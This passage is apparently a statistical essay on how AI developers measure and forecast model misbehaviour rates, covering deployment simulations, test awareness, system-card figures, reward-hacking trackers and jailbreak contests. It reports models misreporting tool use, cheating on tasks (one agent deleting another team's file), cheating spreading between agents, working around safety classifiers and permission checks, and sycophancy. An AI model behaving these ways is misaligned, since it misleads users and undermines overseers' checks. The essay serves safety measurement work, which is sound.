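Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind to the outcomes. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The table shows seven of the 20 categories, as rates per 100,000 replies.

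| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Across all three releases, the forecasts correlated with the actual rates at 0.91 on a log scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

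The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. Both methods have a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

The errors for GPT-5.4 were also lopsided. Five of the 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. A developer who used the forecasts to estimate incident counts would have expected too few incidents of the behaviours that the simulation handled worst.

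### Did the simulation beat simpler forecasts?

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two alternatives. One was OpenAI's existing test of challenging prompts, which uses real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The other assumed that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

The simulation was better than the challenging prompts at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Among disallowed-content categories whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the challenging prompts. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremism, where they had produced no violations from any model and so couldn't predict a change. The simulation was right in all four GPT-5.4 cases, but these were the only ones of the 13 that weren't retrospective.

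The comparison with the previous model's rates was the main preregistered test, and the simulation did not pass it. Its score was better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score was the negative log-likelihood per reply, which measures how improbable the observed counts were under each forecast. For a forecast p and an observed rate θ, it is

−[θ log p + (1 − θ) log(1 − p)]

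This score gives much more weight to common behaviours. Underestimating fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5 was penalised about 40 times as much as underestimating extremism by a factor of 3.5. The simulation did much worse than the old rates on fabricated facts and much better on lying about tools. Because both behaviours are common, these differences had large effects on the average, but they nearly cancelled out. Calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining difference. For a developer mainly worried about rare, severe behaviours, the average is weak evidence for or against the simulation.

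The result also depended on a correction. With the forecasts as registered on 20 April, the simulation had the better average, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.20). The researchers then found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. This error had made the old rates look like a worse forecast than they were.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the old rates in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. This is useful evidence, but the comparison favours the simulation because it includes only categories where the old rates were wrong by at least that factor. A developer can't tell before release which categories those will be.

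### Where the errors came from

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. At these rates, the developer would expect 17 cases in a million replies but get 352.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own later conversations. This splits each error into two factors:

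actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / rate on its own conversations) × (rate on its own conversations / forecast)

The first factor measures how far the simulated environment differed from the real product, since the model and the conversations are the same. The second measures the change in users' conversations between the two releases. Differences in the environment caused most of the largest errors. If the simulation had matched the product exactly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

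This is encouraging, since a developer can fix software more easily than predict what users will do. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was generating the simulated replies with different software from the real product's, and they say they have since addressed this. But they tested the breakdown on only one release, GPT-5.4, which followed a fairly similar model. A release that gave users a major new tool could change their conversations much more.

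Conversations also change between releases. For the typical category, the violation rate varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although updates to the product's instructions may explain some of this. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period to cover seasonal changes, but now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools read and change files, websites and other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. This simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only network services. A judge model,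 asked to pick the real session from a real and a simulated one, chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked these resources, the judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time.

### Testing on someone else's users

Outside evaluators can't replay private conversations, so they need a public substitute such as WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five recent OpenAI models rewrite the final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with rates in actual use.

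The old conversations were surprisingly informative. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate, across behaviours whose rates spanned four orders of magnitude. In Williams and colleagues' version of the test, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Predictions from WildChat were also right 64% of the time about which of two models would have the lower rate of a behaviour. That is better than chance, but too unreliable for choosing between two similar models.

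WildChat differs greatly from current use. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. Predictions were worst for six behaviours linked to agents and tools, which such conversations rarely involve. Sheahan and Carroll put the errors for these behaviours at about 37 times those for the rest. This can't be a ratio of average multiplicative errors, because they report an average of only 3.6 for a group of eight behaviours that includes all six. The errors for the six behaviours do seem clearly larger, but I would not rely on the figure of 37.

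### Does the model behave differently in a test?

A measured rate can also be too low because the model recognises the test and behaves better than usual. Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that it is a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real or as tests, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For six groups of conventional tests, it did so 98.9% to 100% of the time, often because of obvious features such as exam-style questions.

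GPT-5.2's written reasoning explicitly referred to a possible alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, compared with 26.8% of tests designed to detect scheming. The rate was lower in simulation, so simulating conversations doesn't seem to have increased test awareness. This evidence covers chat, and it depends on the written reasoning revealing what affects the model's behaviour.

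### Behaviours too rare to forecast

Each earlier model contributed about 200,000 conversations. If a behaviour occurs once in 200,000 messages, which is OpenAI's stated limit, a forecast from one model's traffic would include one example on average, and 37% of the time it would include none. Even the forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 for extremism was based on only two or three violations.

New kinds of misbehaviour need to be more common than known kinds before an audit can reliably find them. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would recognise any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. They then calculated how common a behaviour must be to have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They chose 0.5% so that, with up to ten new behaviours, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%. The resulting rate was 0.00286%,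 or one in 35,000 conversations, at which a behaviour would be expected to appear about 20 times.

The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's traffic. In a retrospective test, it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. But calculator hacking was only one behaviour, and a fairly common one, so this result is weak evidence for the assumption that the audit never misses anything that appears ten times.

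For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, citing methods from Jones and colleagues and Angell and colleagues, among others. They add that even these methods would miss failures that depend on a new capability that never comes up in old conversations. OpenAI therefore uses the simulation in addition to adversarial testing.

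### Rates from real traffic

Developers have also published rates from conversations with models already in use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of Claude, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe".

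The next table puts several published figures on the same scale.

| What the developer counted | Rate per 100,000 | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Replies reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, GPT-5.4 (Williams and colleagues) | 5.2 | Replies |
| Replies encouraging unhealthy dependence, GPT-5.4 (Williams and colleagues) | 32.1 | Replies |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs, Claude (Sharma and colleagues) | 76 | Conversations |
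| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs, Claude (Sharma and colleagues) | 48 | Conversations |
| Sycophancy, Claude (Anthropic) | 9,000 | Conversations seeking personal guidance |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 150 | Weekly users |

The rates in the first and third rows aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that Claude distorts beliefs 15 times as often as ChatGPT. A conversation contains many replies, and the worst examples in Sharma and colleagues' study built up over 30 to 50 exchanges or more. The study's "severe" category also includes fabricated information, while the OpenAI category covers only beliefs related to mental illness.

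The 9% sycophancy rate applies only to conversations that sought personal guidance, which were about 6% of the sample, so it amounts to about 0.5% of all conversations. Anthropic also filtered the sample for unique users, which gives heavy users less weight than they have in actual traffic. If heavy users get sycophantic answers more often, multiplying the published rate by the number of conversations would undercount sycophantic conversations.

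The ChatGPT figure in the last row is a share of users, not a model failure rate. ChatGPT now has more than one billion weekly users, so 0.15% would be at least 1.5 million people a week if the 2025 rate still held. OpenAI reported that its update cut unsatisfactory replies about self-harm and suicide by an estimated 65%, but it didn't publish the remaining rate. The 9% failure rate from OpenAI's test can't be used instead, because the test was deliberately difficult. Applying it to the 0.05% of 2.5 billion daily messages that show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent would give a meaningless total of over 110,000 bad replies a day.

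Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the chatbot would have Claude's rate, and the rate depends heavily on what people discuss. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of Claude's use.

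### From a violation to a harm

A violating reply may hurt nobody, for example because the user ignores it. Ignoring harms that come from replies the judge considers safe, the expected number of harms is

Q × μ × h

where h is the average number of harms per violation. For most kinds of violation, nobody knows h. It can also exceed 1, since one action by an agent may affect thousands of people.

Sharma and colleagues came closest to measuring this step. They distinguished the potential for distortion from signs in the conversation that it had happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written for them. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of the sampled conversations (roughly 720) and signs of distorted actions in 0.018% (roughly 270). In its summary of the study, Anthropic calls these signs reasonable evidence but not confirmation.

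The researchers consider these rates likely lower bounds, because people may act on bad advice without realising it, or realise it later and never return to tell the chatbot. User ratings don't solve this problem, because although users who seemed to regret their actions rated those conversations less favourably than average, users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs rated theirs more favourably. The people most misled may therefore be the least likely to complain. However, an automated judge could push the rates up by mistaking jokes or fiction for real distress.

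Some harms also build up over many replies, none of which would count as a violation on its own. Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss such patterns. A test that grades only the final reply has a similar weakness, even though the judge can read the earlier conversation.

### What incident reports can add

Incident databases collect harms that journalists, users or researchers have noticed. The AI Incident Database, the best-known public one, had a little over 1,300 entries by mid-2026, covering many years and all kinds of AI. At the rates Williams and colleagues measured, 700,000 GPT-5.4 replies would contain about 10,000 flagged behaviours, most of them probably too minor for anyone to report.

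An incident database can't provide a violation rate, because it doesn't record how many queries caused no harm, and reporting depends on publicity as well as severity. The number of entries can also differ greatly from the number of harmful actions. In August 2026, outside researchers discovered that a swarm of OpenAI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a public wiki, which The Next Web dates to May. A database might record all of those edits as a single incident.

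An absence of reports is weak evidence of safety. If people report one harm in 1,000, a year with no reports is compatible with up to about 3,000 harms, by the rule of three. A few confirmed incidents are much more informative when a forecast implied almost none, because they show that the forecast, or its assumption of independence, was wrong.

Developers can also search their own traffic for failures that nobody has reported. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find unknown misbehaviour from users' responses. This could reveal problems that a fixed list of categories omits, although it works best when users notice the failure.

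A developer who has the conversation behind an incident can generate 1,000 new replies to it. If 300 are violations, anyone who sends a similar request is at risk, and a shared template could cause a burst of incidents. If none are, p(x) for that conversation is probably below 0.3%, and the incident may be one of many rare failures spread across ordinary traffic. The original reply should not count towards the estimate, because the developer chose the conversation knowing that reply was a violation.

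## Which statistics are published, and which decisions do they suit?

Most published safety figures for current models are mean rates or attack success rates. Each can support some decisions, but readers often can't convert either into a figure for the number of queries or attempts they care about.

### Average rates of safe responses

Developers usually publish a report called a system card with each new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a harmless response rate, which is the share of clearly harmful prompts for which the model's response did not help with the harm. The prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Subtracting the harmless response rate from 100% gives the violation rate.

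| Model | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% (± 0.73) | 0.47% (± 0.08) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% (± 0.16) | 1.46% (± 0.14) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% (± 0.15) | 0.80% (± 0.07) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% (± 0.21) | 0.46% (± 0.07) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.91% (± 0.20) | Not available |

Fable 5.1 has the highest rate of the five models on the API, which other companies use to build products. On claude.ai, where Anthropic adds its own instructions, Fable 5.1's rate is 11 times lower than on the API and less than a third of Opus 5's. A company choosing between them would therefore reach opposite conclusions from the two columns.

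The margins of error are hard to interpret. Fable 5.1's margin on the API is more than four times Opus 5's, but the usual formula would make it only 1.2 times as large if the sample sizes were equal. The sample sizes or the method of calculation may have differed. Anthropic doesn't give the number of prompts, the samples per prompt or the temperature alongside these results, and refers to the Opus 5 system card for the method.

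Multiplying these rates by query volume does not give an incident count, because every prompt was harmful by design. The tests also left out the monitoring that Anthropic adds in production. The grading was deliberately strict, and many flagged responses about illegal drugs discouraged their use but included procedural detail.

Anthropic also reports that monitoring of real use inside the company caught the model working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. If agent runs had 300 completions each, and each completion had an independent 0.01% chance of this, about 3% of runs would contain a case. The true share could be much lower, because 0.01% is an upper limit on the rate the monitoring caught, or higher if the monitoring missed many cases.

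For longer conversations, the statistic is the share in which the model behaved appropriately throughout, so one bad reply fails the conversation. A new set of tests on influence operations has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. If a model passed all 160, an evaluator could safely count only the 16 scenarios, because conversations from the same scenario probably resemble each other. This gives an upper bound of 17% on the failure rate, compared with about 2% if the rule of three is applied to all 160 conversations as though they were independent.

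### Cheating rates across scenarios

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's own safety tests. The tracker measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task, as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using. Among 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rate, 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

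The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. With one variant per scenario, there would be 125 runs and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, so some scenarios must have more than one variant.

Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, about as wide as 140 independent runs would produce. The interval is narrow enough to distinguish Opus 5.5 from Gemini 3.8 Flash, but not reliably from Google's Gemini 4 Neon, whose score of 8.0% also has sampling error.

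As with models A and B, a score of 4% could come from constant cheating in one scenario or occasional cheating in all 25. In the first case, a company whose agents mostly work in that scenario would see cheating in most runs, while other companies might see none. To forecast incidents, a company would need the cheating rate for each scenario and the share of its own work that resembles that scenario.

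Cheating can also spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Of the agents that could see a teammate's cheat that had passed the check, 94% cheated, compared with 33% of first-round agents, whose shared record was empty. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

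At the 2% rate, the expected number of cheats among all 256 agents would be about five. If a quarter of the agents had a cheating neighbour, it would be about 32. A rate measured on agents working alone could therefore badly underestimate incidents among agents that share their work.

The UK AI Security Institute uses a language model to flag cheating in both whole runs and individual actions. Reporting both rates would let readers see whether cheating clusters within runs. The institute treats its results as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. This is reasonable as long as the model wrongly flags fewer cases than it misses.

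### Attack results at different numbers of attempts

Results from public competitions can give very different impressions depending on the statistic. In a month-long contest in 2025, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successful attacks in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, or 3.4% of attempts. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, summarises what appears to be the same contest as one violation every 25 chats, but also as a 100% attack success rate. All three figures can be correct, because the 100% means that at least one attack succeeded against each target. It therefore can't show which target was hardest to attack.

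The same limitation applies to a later contest reported in Gray Swan's *Latest News*, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and succeeded against every model. The success rate per attempt still distinguishes models at that scale. In the company's November 2026 contest, it ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

An average per attempt doesn't describe every attacker, though. Gray Swan also reports 157,308 successes in 5.7 million messages from 4,508 participants, or 2.8% per message. If every message had that chance, someone who sent 100 messages would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Only 26% of participants ever succeeded. Many may have sent just a few messages, but skill and the choice of target probably matter too.

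Some published figures are ambiguous. Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the Claude Fable 5 system card gives a 0.41% success rate for attacks on coding agents, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the rate per attempt and attempts are independent, attackers could break between 0.41% and 56% of scenarios within 200 attempts. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts, the rate per attempt could be as low as 0.002%.

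Faisal similarly reports that attacks on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded in "94.3% of 15 attempts". This probably means that 94.3% of cases had at least one success within 15 attempts, since 94.3% of 15 isn't a whole number. If the attempts were independent, the average success rate per attempt would then be between 17% and 94%.

The tracker's tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse avoid this ambiguity by stating that the figure is the chance of a break within one attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's rates are 1.4% for chemical misuse and 2.9% for biological misuse. Measuring how quickly risk grows with repeated attempts would require results at several attempt counts, which these rates don't provide.

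Results from more realistic attacks are harder to convert to a different number of attempts. Anthropic tests its cybersecurity safeguards with an automated attacker that can make up to 400 calls, see which ones were blocked, and return to an earlier point to try something else. Anthropic runs the test eight times per model. Because each call can depend on earlier answers, the formulas for independent attempts can't predict the result for 40 or 4,000 calls.

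Testers from Trajectory Labs, an outside company, sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours but got no working exploit from it alone. In four sessions, they did get one by combining its answers to individually permitted requests with help from a less capable model. A judge that labelled each of Fable 5.1's answers separately might have found no violations in those sessions.

### Legal thresholds and the example of aviation

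Anthropic says its compliance framework covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The California act defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people in one incident. It requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their own risk thresholds. Under the EU code, developers should define tiers of risk and decide which are acceptable, and they may express their estimates in words or numbers.

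To turn a threshold for the size of a harm into an acceptable violation rate μ, a developer would also need to choose a query volume, a period and a tolerable probability of the harm. For example, keeping the chance of any violation in a billion queries below 1% requires μ to be below about one in 100 billion.

Under US and European guidance for large civil aircraft, a catastrophic failure condition should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, confirming that rate through direct testing would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight.

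Engineers instead calculate the probability from parts they can test. If each of two independent systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Engineers also look for causes that could disable both systems at once. No single failure is allowed to be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. Once aircraft are in service, airlines record flight hours and report failures, so regulators can check the assumptions behind the calculation.

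Language model developers could do something similar with safeguards. If a model produces a violation once in 10,000 queries and a filter misses one violation in 1,000, a violation would reach the user in only one query in ten million. But this assumes the filter's misses are unrelated to the model's failures, and an unusual wording might well cause both. Aviation has no ready solution, because its guidance doesn't assign failure probabilities to software. It sets stricter requirements for developing and checking software whose failure would be more serious.

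How strict a target is also depends on its unit. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, a target of one violation per billion queries would allow two or three violations a day, though it may sound as strict as the aviation target.

### Matching statistics to decisions

| Decision | Most suitable statistic | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing releases | Difference in mean violation rate on the same queries, with an interval | Sharing queries removes much of the noise from variation between them |
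| Forecasting a moderation workload | Share of outputs flagged, multiplied by query volume | Reviewers have to read false flags as well as real violations |
| Resisting a persistent attacker | Any-violation rate at several values of k, up to the attacker's budget | Rankings can reverse as attempts increase |
| Deciding on a harm where one event is unacceptable | Deployment any-violation probability, calculated from an upper bound on μ | A test with no violations gives an estimate of zero even when the risk is substantial |
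| Finding queries to fix | p(x) for each query, from repeated samples | An average can't identify which queries fail |

The true violation rate can be a very poor guide to moderation workload. In the earlier example, a judge wrongly flags one safe output in 1,000, and one output in 100,000 is a violation. With ten million outputs a day, the judge would flag about 10,090, of which 90 would be real violations. Reading all the flagged outputs at two minutes each would take about 340 hours a day. The team would also need to know how much the number of flags varies from day to day, because staffing for the average would leave a backlog after a day with unusually many flags.

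When even one harmful event is unacceptable, sampling alone is rarely enough. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of an event over a deployment of Q queries is at most 1%, a developer would need about 300 × Q test outputs without a violation. A developer in this position has to rely on independent safeguards, limit who can use the model, or not release it. Extrapolated tail estimates may be a good reason not to release a model, but they are a much weaker reason to approve one because they can miss whole kinds of failure.

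Comparing releases is easier, because an error often matters less when it affects both models equally. The evaluator should use the intended product's system prompt and settings, as the reversal between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 shows. Comparing severe violations separately is also sensible, because a large fall in minor ones could otherwise hide an increase in severe ones.

### Should a report have one headline number?

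The main argument for a headline number is that people will read it. The system card for Claude Fable 5 is 319 pages long, according to Digital Applied, and few customers will compare several documents of that length. Gray Swan's cheating rate lets a buyer see quickly that some models cheat in most runs and others in very few. A single number also makes it harder for developers to publicise only their best results, if an evaluator fixes the statistic in advance.

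A single number can't rank models for every purpose. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection (attacks hidden in material an agent reads), but cheated more often than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. Developers may also improve the headline number without reducing other risks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes several approaches, including fixed tests, monitoring, deployment simulation and adversarial audits, and discusses the limits of each.

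A headline number is probably useful for comparing releases if its unit and number of attempts appear next to it. It shouldn't be the basis for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

### The minimum a report should state

A reader who wants to convert a published figure to another query volume or number of attempts needs at least the following:

- what counts as a violation, and whether the rate is per output, conversation, user or agent run
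- where the queries came from, and how the evaluator selected and weighted them
- the number of queries, the samples per query, and how many queries had zero violations, one violation, two violations and so on
- the model version, system prompt, temperature, truncation settings and active safeguards
- whether attempts were independent or could depend on earlier answers
- the judge's estimated error rates, with the number of human labels behind them

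Violation counts by query take up little space and can be converted into several other statistics. Suppose an evaluator draws 10,000 queries at random from a product's traffic and samples ten outputs for each. Of these queries, 9,988 have no violations, eight have one, two have two, and two have nine. That makes 30 violations in 100,000 outputs, a μ of 0.03%. If the judge is accurate, the product should produce about 300 violations per million queries.

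That forecast has a relative error of about 44%, because two queries account for 18 of the 30 violations. If the 30 violations were independent, the error would be 18%. The any-violation rate is 0.12% at ten attempts, and Chen and colleagues' estimator gives 0.076% at five. Estimating the rate beyond ten attempts would require an assumption about how p(x) is distributed, and 12 failing queries are too few to test that assumption well.
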